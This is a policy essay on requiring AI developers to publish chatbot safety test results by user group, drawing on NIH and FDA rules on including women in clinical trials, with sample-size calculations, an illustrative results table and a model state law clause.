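There are still good reasons to consider groups. Wittes admits to being increasingly worried that some of them matter, and mentions a heart failure trial in which patients in Russia and Georgia showed no benefit while the combined results elsewhere were close to what the researchers had predicted. Roes says European regulators rely on group results to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for everyone who would take it.

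### How many cases an AI test needs

Comparing safety between user groups is easier than testing for an interaction. The drug trial has to compare men and women with and without the drug, which makes four sets of patients. A developer checking whether its model fails teenagers more often than adults compares only two sets of replies, so the fourfold increase doesn't apply. The increase does apply if the developer wants to know whether a new safeguard helped teenagers as much as adults, because that requires results for both groups before and after the change.

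A hypothetical chatbot gives unsafe replies to 10% of requests from a group that makes up 5% of its users, and to 1% of requests from everyone else. Its overall unsafe-response rate is 1.45%, close to the majority's 1%. If the developer runs 1,000 test cases in proportion to use, only 50 will represent the smaller group, and about five of those will produce unsafe replies. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 4% to 21%. The developer could detect the problem but could not estimate its size precisely.

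Smaller gaps need many more cases. Suppose the true rates are 2% for adults and 4% for teenagers, and the developer wants 80% power with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of cases in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 – 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in pass-or-fail results. The last term is the gap squared, so the number of cases needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 cases per group.

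If teenagers made up 5% of the test cases, the developer would have to run 22,800 cases to include 1,140 teenagers. It makes more sense to test equal numbers of teenagers and adults, then weight the results by each group's share of users to get the overall rate.

Guarding against false alarms requires more cases, which is another reason to plan few comparisons. One simple correction divides the 5% limit by the number of planned comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each has a limit of 0.25%, and the developer would need about 2,170 cases per group to keep 80% power.

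#### Repeating the same prompt

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on another. Developers therefore often run each prompt several times. Counting every run as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence, because some prompts are much harder than others, and a prompt that produces one unsafe reply is more likely to produce another.

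Suppose the developer runs each prompt ten times and the correlation between runs is 0.5. At a failure rate of 2 to 4%, this means that if one reply to a prompt is unsafe, another reply to it will also be unsafe about half the time. The required number of runs rises by a factor of

1 + (10 – 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.

The developer needs about 6,270 runs per group (627 prompts with ten runs each) instead of 1,140 independent cases. With only 114 prompts, 1,140 runs would provide about as much information as 207 independent cases.

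Running each prompt several times is still useful when good prompts are scarce, for example because people with a particular disability have to help write them. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, ten runs of each cut the number of prompts needed from 1,140 to 627, but no number of runs can cut it below 570. The correlation will vary between tests, so the developer should estimate it from its own results and publish it.

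The same problem can arise even when the prompts look different. If a tester writes 57 questions and has an AI model rephrase each one 20 times, the result is 1,140 prompts but far fewer independent cases.

#### No failures at all

If a model produces no unsafe replies in 300 independent test cases for a group, its true failure rate for that group could still be nearly 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 requests, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without one.

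A possible rate of 1% may be acceptable for a mild fault, but it would be alarming if the fault were encouraging suicide and the product had millions of users.

### Where an AI test is easier than a trial

The main objection to large trials was their cost, and that objection is much weaker for AI. Researchers screened nearly 362,000 men to find 12,866 suitable ones for one all-male heart disease trial, and the Institute of Medicine accepted that including women would have added a substantial cost. An AI developer can produce another 1,000 replies in minutes, although it still has to write the prompts and grade the replies.

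So a legislature has less reason to settle for the low-powered comparisons that NIH accepted. For the hazards most likely to hurt the user, such as self-harm, it could reasonably expect developers to run enough cases to detect a gap of a stated size. It would have to base that size on how large a gap would matter to users, as NIH does for patients. With 100,000 cases per group, a developer could find a statistically significant difference between rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, which most users would not care about.

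AI testers can also give the same case to every group, whereas a medical trial can't treat one patient first as a man and then as a woman. A difference in results between groups therefore can't be due to one group getting harder prompts.

Using the same prompts for both groups can also greatly reduce the sample size needed. In the example of 2% against 4%, about 400 shared prompts would be enough, instead of 1,140 in each group, if every prompt that fails for adults also fails for teenagers and some others fail only for teenagers. If failures in the two groups are unrelated, sharing prompts does not reduce the sample size. The number needed will usually be between these two figures.

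### Where it is harder

NIH's requirement to judge outcomes without bias is hard to meet in an AI test. In a good drug trial, the person assessing a patient often doesn't know which treatment the patient received. But someone grading a chatbot's reply has to know who the user is to judge whether the reply is safe for them. A grader who expects teenagers to be at risk may mark a borderline reply to a teenager more harshly than the risk justifies.

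Testing more cases does not correct a biased grader. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are unsafe in both English and Swahili. The automatic grader catches every unsafe reply, but it wrongly flags 1% of safe replies in English and 3% in Swahili. The developer would measure an unsafe-reply rate of about 3.0% in English and 4.9% in Swahili. With enough cases, this false difference would become highly statistically significant.

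People who read both languages would need to check about 770 safe replies in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a false-alarm rate of 3% in one language and 1% in the other. Expert grading may therefore be the main expense of an AI test. It is also the part a developer is most likely to skimp on, because a table of results can look precise without it.

The 95% interval accounts for chance in which prompts a tester drew from a larger pool, but not for another source of error, which is a pool unlike what people really ask. *The Importance of Broad Representation in Clinical Studies* (2025) treats a representative sample as a condition for applying a study's conclusions to a population. Piantadosi has disputed this for drug trials, arguing that differences between the participants and the public matter only if they change how the treatment works.

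For AI, both views are partly right. Researchers can test whether a model treats two groups differently on a given set of requests without using typical requests, but they need typical ones to tell a parent how often the model will fail a teenager in ordinary use. Even a fair comparison on difficult prompts may be a poor guide to the gap between groups on ordinary ones, because the model may handle those equally well for everyone.

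A trial also follows real patients to see whether they recover, while an AI test usually assesses only the text of a reply. A teenager might ignore bad advice, or be hurt by a reply that the grader thought harmless. Testing more simulated users would not show how replies affect real ones, so the developer should describe its result as a rate of unsafe replies, not a rate of harm.

### A model results table

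A good results table shows how much evidence there is for each group and which comparisons the developer chose before seeing the data. A recommendation in the American Statistical Association's response to NIH on measuring the impact of research would suit AI testing well. Under this proposal, researchers would briefly state whether they chose a subgroup using the same data that produced the result and, if so, how they adjusted for that.

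The table below shows results from an invented test of one model on requests about self-harm. The other groups are compared with the adults in the first row, who write in English and mention no mental health condition. The developer used 1,200 prompts and ran each one at most once per group. The smaller groups received a random selection of these prompts, translated where necessary. Each gap is calculated only from the prompts that both groups received.

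| User group | Test cases | Unsafe replies | Unsafe-response rate (95% interval) | Gap with adults, in percentage points (95% interval) | Planned comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,200 | 24 | 2.0% (1.3 to 3.0) | – | – |
| Under 18, correctly identified | 1,200 | 48 | 4.0% (3.0 to 5.3) | +2.0 (0.9 to 3.1) | Yes |
| Under 18, mistaken for adults | 1,200 | 66 | 5.5% (4.3 to 6.9) | +3.5 (2.4 to 4.6) | Yes |
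| Adults with depression | 300 | 9 | 3.0% (1.6 to 5.6) | +1.0 (–1.0 to 3.0) | Yes |
| Adults aged 75 or over | 60 | 0 | 0% (0 to 6.0) | Too few cases to tell | Yes |
| Adults writing in Tagalog | 200 | 12 | 6.0% (3.5 to 10.2) | +4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) | No, noticed among ten languages |

Below the table, the developer should give the model version, which safeguards were on, the source of the prompts and the grader's error rate for each group. If it ran the prompts more than once, it should also give the number of runs and widen the intervals to allow for correlation between runs.

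The evidence is strong for teenagers. Both gaps would remain significant after a correction for four planned comparisons, and the model performs even worse when it mistakes a teenager for an adult.

The result for people aged 75 or over is the least informative in the table, although it looks like the best. With only 60 cases, their true rate could be three times that of the other adults. The developer should run more cases before it says anything about this group. For adults with depression, the interval runs from one point below other adults' rate to three points above it. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the model is equally safe for this group.

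The gap for Tagalog is larger than either gap for teenagers, and its interval excludes zero. But the developer picked it after looking at ten languages, and ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The developer should write new prompts, test Tagalog again as a planned comparison, and publish the second result whatever it is.

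## Writing the duty and attaching a consequence

A developer could publish a table like the one above voluntarily. To require it, a legislature has to decide who must publish the results, which excuses it will accept and what happens to a developer that doesn't publish. Congress settled most of this for medical research in 1993, but it did not add a duty to publish until 2016.

### The 1993 Act, clause by clause

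The main duty falls on NIH's director, not on researchers. The current text of *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research*, in the U.S. Code, requires the director to ensure that women take part "in each project" of clinical research that NIH conducts or supports. The matching duty for minority groups lacks the words "in each project", so NIH could arguably have met it by including them in only some studies. NIH's own policy, however, expects women and minority groups to be included in every study. An AI rule would similarly need to require results for each model. If it required them only for a developer's "models", the developer could test one and release others untested.

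The duty applies when researchers apply for funding. Since fiscal year 1995, the Act has barred NIH from approving a proposal that doesn't specify how the study will comply. Under the 1993 text, which the Institute of Medicine reprinted, reviewers also had to treat compliance as part of a proposal's scientific merit. GAO had found in 1990 that reviewers' instructions conflicted, and this requirement ended the conflict.

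The next duty is to design trials so that they allow a valid analysis of whether a treatment affects women or minorities differently. NIH applied it only to phase III trials, because officials believed Congress had in mind advanced studies that could soon change how doctors treat patients. The 1993 clause didn't require anyone to publish the analysis until Congress amended it in December 2016, for grants awarded from December 2017. Researchers must now send the results to the government's public registry of trials, and NIH must, "as appropriate", consider whether they did so before giving them another grant. This reporting duty mostly covers trials of products that the FDA regulates, so it usually wouldn't apply to a trial of a talking therapy.

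The Act allows exceptions for participants' health, for the purpose of the research, and for any other circumstances the NIH director designates. The third exception could have defeated the requirement, but NIH kept it narrow by having the director decide case by case, on an institute's recommendation and with a compelling reason. A clinical trial may also be exempt if "substantial scientific data" show no significant difference between the sexes.

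Researchers can never use cost to justify leaving women out of a clinical trial. In other clinical research, they can consider cost if someone has collected, or is collecting, data of comparable quality on women by other means. For example, a survey of heart patients could leave women out to save money if another survey already covered them equally well. This exception suits AI, because an outside organisation may already have tested the same model on the same user group.

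Finally, each institute's advisory council has to report on compliance, every two years at first and every three since 2016. The 1993 text required only a description of how the institute had complied. The 2016 amendments require numbers, including how many women took part in each research area and how many completed studies had submitted their analysis. A legislature that wants numbers should require them in the original law.

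Congress gave NIH 180 days to publish guidelines. The deadline fell in December 1993, but NIH published them in March 1994. The delay did little harm because the ban on approving non-compliant proposals had a separate start date. Projects that already had funding stayed under the older policy.

### The bar to funding

If reviewers find a plan for including women unacceptable, NIH bars the application from funding, however good the science. NIH staff can lift the bar once the applicant supplies missing information or changes the design.

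GAO's *NIH Has Increased Its Efforts to Include Women in Research* (2000) reports that in fiscal year 1997, reviewers judged about 94% of outside scientists' applications for research on people to be acceptable. They barred about 4% over the inclusion of women and about 2% over the inclusion of minorities.

The 4% is hard to interpret because applicants may have learned what NIH wanted, or reviewers may have been lenient. GAO saw many reviewers comment on the number of women, but it also saw panels accept plans that one of their members had questioned. It couldn't tell how much a weak plan lowered an application's score.

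The bar is better designed than a fine. It lasts until the applicant fixes the plan, so any delay hurts the applicant. It is also mild enough for reviewers to use without feeling that they are ending someone's career.

The bar's main weakness is that it applies to a plan, before anyone has enrolled a patient. After that, NIH mostly helps researchers who fall behind on recruiting women, though it can end the grant if enrolment doesn't improve. The bar also did less for analysis than for inclusion. In 2000 GAO found that NIH's calls for clinical trials told applicants to include women but didn't mention designing the trial for analysis by sex. Some applications for phase III trials had no plan for that analysis, and the reviewers' summaries didn't mention the omission. NIH had made much the same mistake with its application booklet in the 1980s.

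### Law and guidance in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognize only two sexes and to remove what the order called gender ideology from their documents. Other orders ended diversity programs. Several rules on who takes part in medical research used language that these orders targeted, and the rules fared very differently from one another.

NIH's inclusion policy changed little in 2025. In July NIH (2025) replaced "sex/gender" with "sex" and updated its racial and ethnic categories, but repeated the duties in the 1993 Act. The following month NIH (2025) told applicants that the policy "remains substantially unchanged". The new policy lists Middle Eastern or North African people as a minority group, but NIH told researchers to keep reporting in the government's 1997 categories until further notice. Under later guidance, NIH (2025) accepts a study's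 plan to recruit more diverse patients if there is a scientific reason for it.

The FDA's equivalent also rests on a statute but has never taken effect. In December 2022 Congress required sponsors to submit "diversity action plans" for phase III drug trials and some trials of medical devices, with enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The duty applies only to studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, as European Pharmaceutical Review explains. The FDA published a draft in June 2024, then removed it from its website after the 2025 orders without announcing the removal, according to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*. The FDA missed the 26 June 2025 deadline for a final version.

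A court made the FDA restore the draft guidance to its website. Sutter (2025), in *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Guidance Must Return To US FDA Website*, reports the court's view that agencies had not complied thoughtfully with the order on gender ideology. The FDA's page for *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) now carries a notice from the administration that "this page does not reflect reality". The notice doesn't change sponsors' obligations. AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* explains that the statute stands but that the FDA can't require plans without final guidance. This was still true in August 2026, according to *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026) by DecenTrialz, a company that recruits patients for trials. Sponsors had voluntarily submitted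 several hundred plans in 2023 and 2024.

Meanwhile the FDA finished a different document that recommends some of the same things. *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends ways to enrol a representative population, taking account of sex, race, ethnicity, age, disability and other conditions. Its recommendations are not binding, and its title no longer includes the word "diversity".

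The FDA has also redrafted its advice on studying sex differences. *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the January 2026 draft still covers recruiting women and estimating a treatment's effects in each sex. When final, it will replace the July 1993 guideline, which ended the FDA's restriction on women in early trials.

NIH's policy on "sex as a biological variable" has no statute of its own. Since 2016 it has required researchers who experiment on vertebrate animals to use both sexes or explain why not. In February 2025 NIH labelled the policy a "historic document". *NIH appears to archive policy requiring female animals in studies* (López Lloreda, 2025) reported the label, and two days later NIH removed it from the web page but left it on the guidance itself. Undark's *The Future of Sex as a Biological Variable in Health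 Research* quotes an anonymous NIH employee who said that staff had removed more than the order required, and that about 800 pages were still missing over a year later. Some scientists wondered whether they would now lose a grant for following the policy.

The policy still applies. In April, NIH (2026) reminded applicants to build sex and age into their study designs and said that reviewers assess whether they have. But compliance was weak well before 2025. Fewer than half of 574 NIH-funded studies published from 2017 to 2024 examined sex differences (Eglovitch, 2026, *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies analyze sex differences*).

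Whether a requirement lasts depends on more than whether it is in a statute. NIH's animal policy is not in a statute and still binds applicants, while the FDA's diversity plans are in one and have no force. The difference between the two statutes is more useful. Congress wrote a start date and a ban on approvals into the 1993 Act, so NIH was bound even if its guidelines were late. In 2022 Congress made the sponsors' duty wait for a document that the FDA could leave unfinished.

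The subject matter probably also helped the policy survive. An administration that insists on two sexes has no obvious reason to stop scientists comparing them, so NIH's inclusion policy might have survived without a statute. A statute also could not protect everything related to the duty. Undark reports that a third of the positions at NIH's women's health office were vacant, and that federal agencies had discouraged the use of dozens of words, including "women". Researchers who were legally required to include women could therefore be nervous about using the word in their applications.

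### What current AI laws require

No frontier AI law in force or about to take effect in the United States requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to report safety results by user group, though one European provision comes closer.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, which is roughly what GAO told Congress about NIH. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, either separately or in a system card. They have to list the languages the model supports, but they don't have to report how safe it is in each one.

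Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Dangerous diet advice from a chatbot to 10,000 teenagers with eating disorders would not count. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more. NIH used almost the same wording in its 1986 request about women.

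New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, so New York's law also focuses on catastrophe. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago couldn't write its own user-group rule.

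Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the signing, requires the same report contents as California's law, which don't include results by user group. But the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the whole list of contents. If Illinois added user-group results to the list, the auditor would check them too, and the state would not need a new inspection system.

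A separate Illinois bill is aimed at one user group, children. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a child protection plan. Like Google's published protections for minors, the plan would not include safety results.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to document accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. The law therefore requires disaggregated results, but they concern accuracy more than safety and go to regulators and business customers instead of the public. A general chatbot is also not high-risk by default. General-purpose models come under other provisions and a voluntary code of practice, which concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks,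 loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties that the American laws share with parts of the European one: transparency reports, system cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. A rule requiring safety results by user group could use any of these documents, but the results would have to be added to them.

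### Finding a lever

Frontier developers don't depend on research grants, so a legislature needs something else that they would mind losing.

#### Government purchasing

Government purchasing of AI products is the closest match to NIH funding, because the government pays in both cases. A state that wants a chatbot for its high schools could refuse to sign a contract until the developer publishes safety results for users under 18. It could lift the refusal the day the results appear, as NIH does with a bar to funding.

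A developer can avoid purchasing conditions by refusing the contract. A university scientist who loses an NIH grant may have no other way to run the trial, but a company with millions of paying customers can turn down a school and keep selling to the same teenagers at home. Purchasing conditions would work best on companies that want government customers, and would not reach a companion app that has none.

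#### Penalties under disclosure laws

The state laws already attach fines to a published report, so this option needs the fewest new enforcement rules. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Those sums are small for these companies. For a developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is far less. A developer with an embarrassing result might prefer to pay. A daily fine for missing results would be closer to what NIH does, because it would grow until the developer fixed the problem.

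#### Approval before release

This is the strongest consequence and the one drug sponsors face. The FDA can refuse even to review an application that lacks required content. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced AI model. The AI policy publication Transformer reports that the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three was law in early December 2026, so Congress could still add a clause on user groups to any of them.

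Creating an approval system just for user-group results would be a mistake. Regulators would have to judge every model before release, and a delay would also keep safety improvements from users. The engrossed Illinois text takes a milder approach. From 2027, it forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. An official could check that a statement contains results for teenagers without deciding whether the results are good enough.

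Another possible rule would bar a developer from serving a user group until it has tested the model for that group. A developer could then drop teenagers, for example, to avoid the work, and those whom the product mistakes for adults would go on using a model that hasn't been tested for them. Keeping women out of early drug trials backfired in much the same way.

#### Action against deceptive claims

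The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can already act against companies that deceive consumers. They would have a case against a developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed the opposite. California's SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, so it wouldn't apply.

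Deception law depends on the developer saying something. A company that publishes no results for teenagers and makes no claims about them has not obviously deceived anyone, and after a few lawsuits other companies might say less. Deception law is therefore a poor replacement for a reporting duty, but it works well alongside one, because a developer that has to publish a rate can be sued if the rate is false.

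A daily penalty combined with a bar on government purchases looks like the best choice for a first rule. The penalty reaches companies that don't sell to governments, and the bar gives those that do another reason to comply quickly.

### Objections

#### Cost

Suppose a rule covers four user groups and a comparison group, and requires 1,200 test cases per group for each of five hazards. The developer would have to grade 30,000 replies. If experts read them all, at five minutes each and $100 an hour, the grading would cost $250,000 per model. If they checked a tenth and left the rest to an automatic grader, it would cost $25,000. Every group can receive the same prompts, so the developer would need 6,000 of them. Writing good ones might cost more than either kind of grading, but the developer can reuse some for its next model.

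Large companies can afford this, so cost should not excuse them. A start-up with 20 employees may not be able to afford it, which is a reason to exempt small developers.

#### Trade secrets

California lets developers redact trade secrets from their reports, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The engrossed Illinois bill allows auditors to read the unredacted version.

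A developer has a fair claim to keep its test prompts private, partly because a competitor could train a model to pass them. But a competitor can't copy a model by learning that it responds unsafely to, say, 4% of teenagers' requests about self-harm, and OpenAI already publishes scores for users under 18. Customers might leave a company over a bad unsafe-response rate, which is a reason to publish it.

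#### Compelled speech

The most serious legal objection in the United States is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts have been more tolerant of rules that require plain factual information about a product than of rules that require a company to give an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on the part of a California law that required online businesses to report how their services might harm children, largely because the requirement forced them to judge what content was harmful.

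A rule on user groups should therefore require developers to report a count rather than an opinion. The question "How safe is your model for teenagers?" invites the same challenge, while "In how many of these 1,200 cases did the model give a calorie target to a user who had mentioned an eating disorder?" has a factual answer. The specific wording also stops developers from choosing whichever definition of "unsafe" gives the lowest rate. It can't remove the risk of a challenge altogether, because someone still has to decide that giving a calorie target is unsafe, and a developer might disagree. Letting the developer print its disagreement next to the number would help.

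Purchasing conditions are less exposed to this objection, since a company that dislikes them can decline to bid.

#### Federal policy on ideological bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. Critics could describe reporting results by race or sex as the first step towards forcing models to treat every group alike.

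A reporting duty does not dictate a model's answers. A developer that finds a gap between user groups but believes its model's answers are accurate can publish the gap and explain it. Someone who suspects models of bias against conservatives or Christians would need the same kind of test, with different user profiles.

A second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also directed officials to identify laws that make developers alter truthful outputs or disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order called for a federal law to override state AI rules, except those on child safety and states' own purchasing. The safest way for a state legislature to start is to require results for users under 18, where the evidence is also strongest.

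Wording also matters. The FDA's draft on "diversity action plans" stalled, while its guidance on "enhancing participation" became final. A drafter loses nothing by writing "age", "language" and "sex" instead of "diversity" or "equity".

### A model clause

The clause below is written for a state. The numbers are starting points.

1. A developer whose AI products had more than one million monthly users in the state last year shall publish safety results by user group for each model it offers to the public. It shall publish them by the day it releases the model or a substantially changed version.
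2. For each hazard and user group in the schedule, the results shall state the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmless requests refused, and the number of independent test cases. They shall give the same figures for a comparison group that received the same requests, and the difference between the groups with its 95% interval. The schedule defines an unsafe response for each hazard.
3. Where the schedule names a gap, the developer shall run enough cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Elsewhere, an unbiased comparison is enough.
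4. A developer may omit a user group only if it publishes strong evidence that the hazard affects the group no differently, or shows that testing would endanger the people taking part. Cost is not a reason, unless someone else has published results of comparable quality for the same version of the model.
5. A developer may withhold test prompts, but not rates or numbers of cases. It shall not collect or infer users' traits in order to comply.
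6. If results are missing or incomplete, the attorney general shall notify the developer. From the 30th day after notice until it publishes them, the developer shall pay $50,000 a day, and no public body in the state may sign a new contract for the model.
7. This section takes effect on 1 January 2028, whether or not any agency has issued guidance. Each year the attorney general shall report how many results were due, published on time, published late, omitted under paragraph 4 and missing.

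A first schedule could be short.

| Hazard | User groups | Gap to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Under 18, correctly identified; under 18, mistaken for adults | 2 percentage points |
| Disordered eating | The same two groups, and users who mention an eating disorder | 2 percentage points |
| Emotional reliance | The same two groups as for self-harm | None named |
| Bad health advice | Women; users of each of the state's five most common languages after English | None named |

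The duty falls on the developer because no agency stands between developers and the public the way NIH stands between Congress and researchers. Coverage depends on the number of users, rather than on computing power as in the state laws, because a small model in a popular companion app can harm more teenagers than a large one used only by engineers. The clause covers only models offered to the public, following NIH's choice of phase III trials, which are the closest to patients.

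Paragraph 2 requires results rather than a plan because for years NIH researchers could satisfy the 1993 Act without sending their analysis to a public registry. The refusal rate is included to identify models that look safe only because they refuse too much.

The schedule should set the gap for each hazard because the same gap can take more cases to detect for one hazard than for another. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% rate takes 1,140 cases per group, while telling 20% from 22% takes about 6,500. A legislature might accept a wider gap for a hazard where every model fails often. Where the schedule names no gap, the developer only has to meet NIH's standard of a valid analysis, and such an analysis can be small. The legislature should tighten this compromise as evidence comes in.

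The exceptions leave out the Act's open-ended third ground because, although NIH used its discretion carefully, an AI developer would use it on its own behalf. The cost rule follows the more lenient of the Act's two, so that a developer can rely on an outside test. The ban on withholding rates is safe here because no hazard in the schedule involves weapons. If the legislature added results for weapons safeguards by language, those rates should go only to the attorney general.

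At $50,000 a day, a developer that went a year without reporting its results would owe $18.25 million, on top of losing the contracts. Paragraph 6 sets no penalty for a bad result, because a developer that could be fined for finding a gap between user groups would have a reason not to look hard for one. NIH likewise doesn't penalize a scientist whose trial finds that a drug works less well in women.

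The clause has a fixed start date because of what happened with the FDA's diversity plans. The clause and its first schedule contain everything a developer needs to comply, so an agency that dislikes the rule can't suspend it by leaving a document in draft. The schedule will still go out of date, so a legislature could require a department to recommend changes to it every year, as California does for the main definitions in its law. The old schedule would stay in force until the legislature voted for a new one.

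## Checking results when the developer runs the tests

The model clause fines a developer that publishes no results, but a developer can avoid the fine by publishing flattering ones. The developer writes the prompts, picks the grader and chooses which version of the model to test, and it loses customers if the results are bad. NIH's history is of limited help with this problem, because the scientists it pays don't usually sell the treatments they study. Drug companies do, and in 1998 the FDA required them to report results by sex.

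### Who pays, tests, checks and publishes

| | NIH grantee | Drug sponsor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | NIH | The sponsor | The developer |
| Who runs the study? | The scientist who won the grant | The sponsor, or doctors it pays | The developer |
| Who checks it? | Outside scientists, before NIH awards the money | FDA staff, before the first test on people and again before the drug goes on sale | Outside evaluators, if the developer invites them |
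| Who publishes? | The scientist, usually in a journal | The sponsor, with a drug label that the FDA approves | The developer, in a system card |

An AI developer resembles a drug sponsor in that it pays for and runs the tests. A cardiologist with an NIH grant may hope for a particular result, but can still publish a good paper if a drug turns out to work less well in women. The same finding may shrink the market for the company that sells the drug. Organisations also tend to be lenient with themselves even when no money is at stake. In 1990, for example, NIH's own laboratories were exempt from its policy on including women.

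Drug sponsors and AI developers both run their own tests, but no US agency receives an AI developer's test plan. Before a sponsor gives a new drug to anyone, it has to send the FDA a plan for the trials and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. It then reports every year while the trials last, typically for two to ten years, and finally submits an application that can run to 250 volumes, according to GAO.

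The FDA is therefore the closer precedent for a developer's incentives. It also had far more power over sponsors than any US regulator now has over AI developers, so if sponsors still neglected results by sex, AI developers would probably neglect results by user group at least as often.

### A binding rule that required less than the advice

The FDA's nonbinding 1993 guideline recommended that trials include enough men and women to detect medically important differences between them. It also recommended that sponsors compare the sexes in their applications and study whether women absorb and clear the drug differently, including because of differences in weight.

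The rule that took effect on 10 August 1998 had the force of law but covered much less. Sponsors had to present their existing safety and efficacy data by sex, age and race, but they did not have to compare the groups. They also had to give the number of participants in each group in their annual reports. The rule set no minimum number of women and no format. Sponsors had to identify any change in dose for sex, age or race, but not for weight.

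The FDA may have kept the rule modest because the agency would have to enforce it. Whatever the reason, a legislature that turns a voluntary AI standard into law should expect pressure to drop the parts the FDA left out. The comparison between groups is the part most worth defending.

### What GAO found in 2001

The FDA kept no central record of women in drug trials, so GAO assembled its own sample. Of the 82 applications to sell entirely new drugs that the FDA received between August 1998 and December 2000, GAO took all 36 that met two main conditions: the FDA had approved the drug or judged it approvable, and the drug was for both men and women. GAO left out vaccines, children's drugs and drugs used in medical imaging, among others. For each drug in the sample, the auditors read three of the sponsor's summaries and the FDA medical officer's review.

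A third of the applications (12 of 36) were missing safety or efficacy data by sex. Six lacked the safety data and eight lacked the efficacy data, so two lacked both. GAO's standard was lenient, since an application passed if it gave results by sex for just one of its studies.

Cost can't explain much of this, because the rule applied only to data the sponsors already had. About 72% of the applications included some comparison of men and women for both safety and efficacy, which the rule left optional, while 67% included the separate figures that the law required. But GAO counted even a single line stating that there was no difference as a comparison. An AI developer could just as easily write "we found no significant differences between user groups" and publish no rates.

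GAO also checked drugs that were still in trials. It drew 100 at random from a list of 3,636, of which 75 were usable and required an annual report to the FDA. The FDA never received 11 of these reports, and another 18 did not count participants by sex, so 29 of the 75 (39%) fell short. This understates the failure rate, because the 75 include a different 18 drugs whose sponsors reported that no study was under way and so had no participants to count. Without those 18, just over half fell short. Because the sample is small, the true figure behind the 39% could be anywhere from about 28% to 50%.

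#### A power the FDA had no system for using

Under the 1998 rule, the FDA could refuse to file an application that lacked the required data, meaning that it would not begin a review. Yet the FDA had approved, or was close to approving, all 12 drugs in GAO's sample whose applications lacked the data. A sponsor could therefore leave out the data and still succeed. The sample doesn't show how often the FDA refused to file applications, because it contained only successful ones.

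FDA officials told GAO that they believed sponsors were meeting the requirements, but the agency had no system for detecting sponsors that weren't. GAO found no evidence that anyone followed up on the missing annual reports. One senior official said the agency didn't rely on those reports to monitor trials. It used other reports from sponsors, which did not have to give the number of participants by sex.

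The FDA's reviewers often didn't discuss sex differences either. Half of the applications reported some difference in safety between men and women, and 17% reported a statistically significant one. No sponsor recommended a different dose for women. That may have been right, because in a quarter of the applications the sponsor found that an apparent sex difference disappeared when it accounted for weight. But 61% of the medical officers' reviews did not discuss the sponsors' safety comparisons, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the reviewer had considered a difference and dismissed it or had never looked for one.

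Enrolment was much better. Women made up 52% of all participants, although only 22% of those in the small early trials that help to set the dose. Every application had enough women to show that the drug worked in women, but GAO's test for this was fairly easy to pass. Where a sponsor hadn't reported a significant benefit in women, GAO generally assumed the largest benefit the sponsor had found anywhere. Having enough women to show that a drug works is also a lower standard than having enough to compare them with men.

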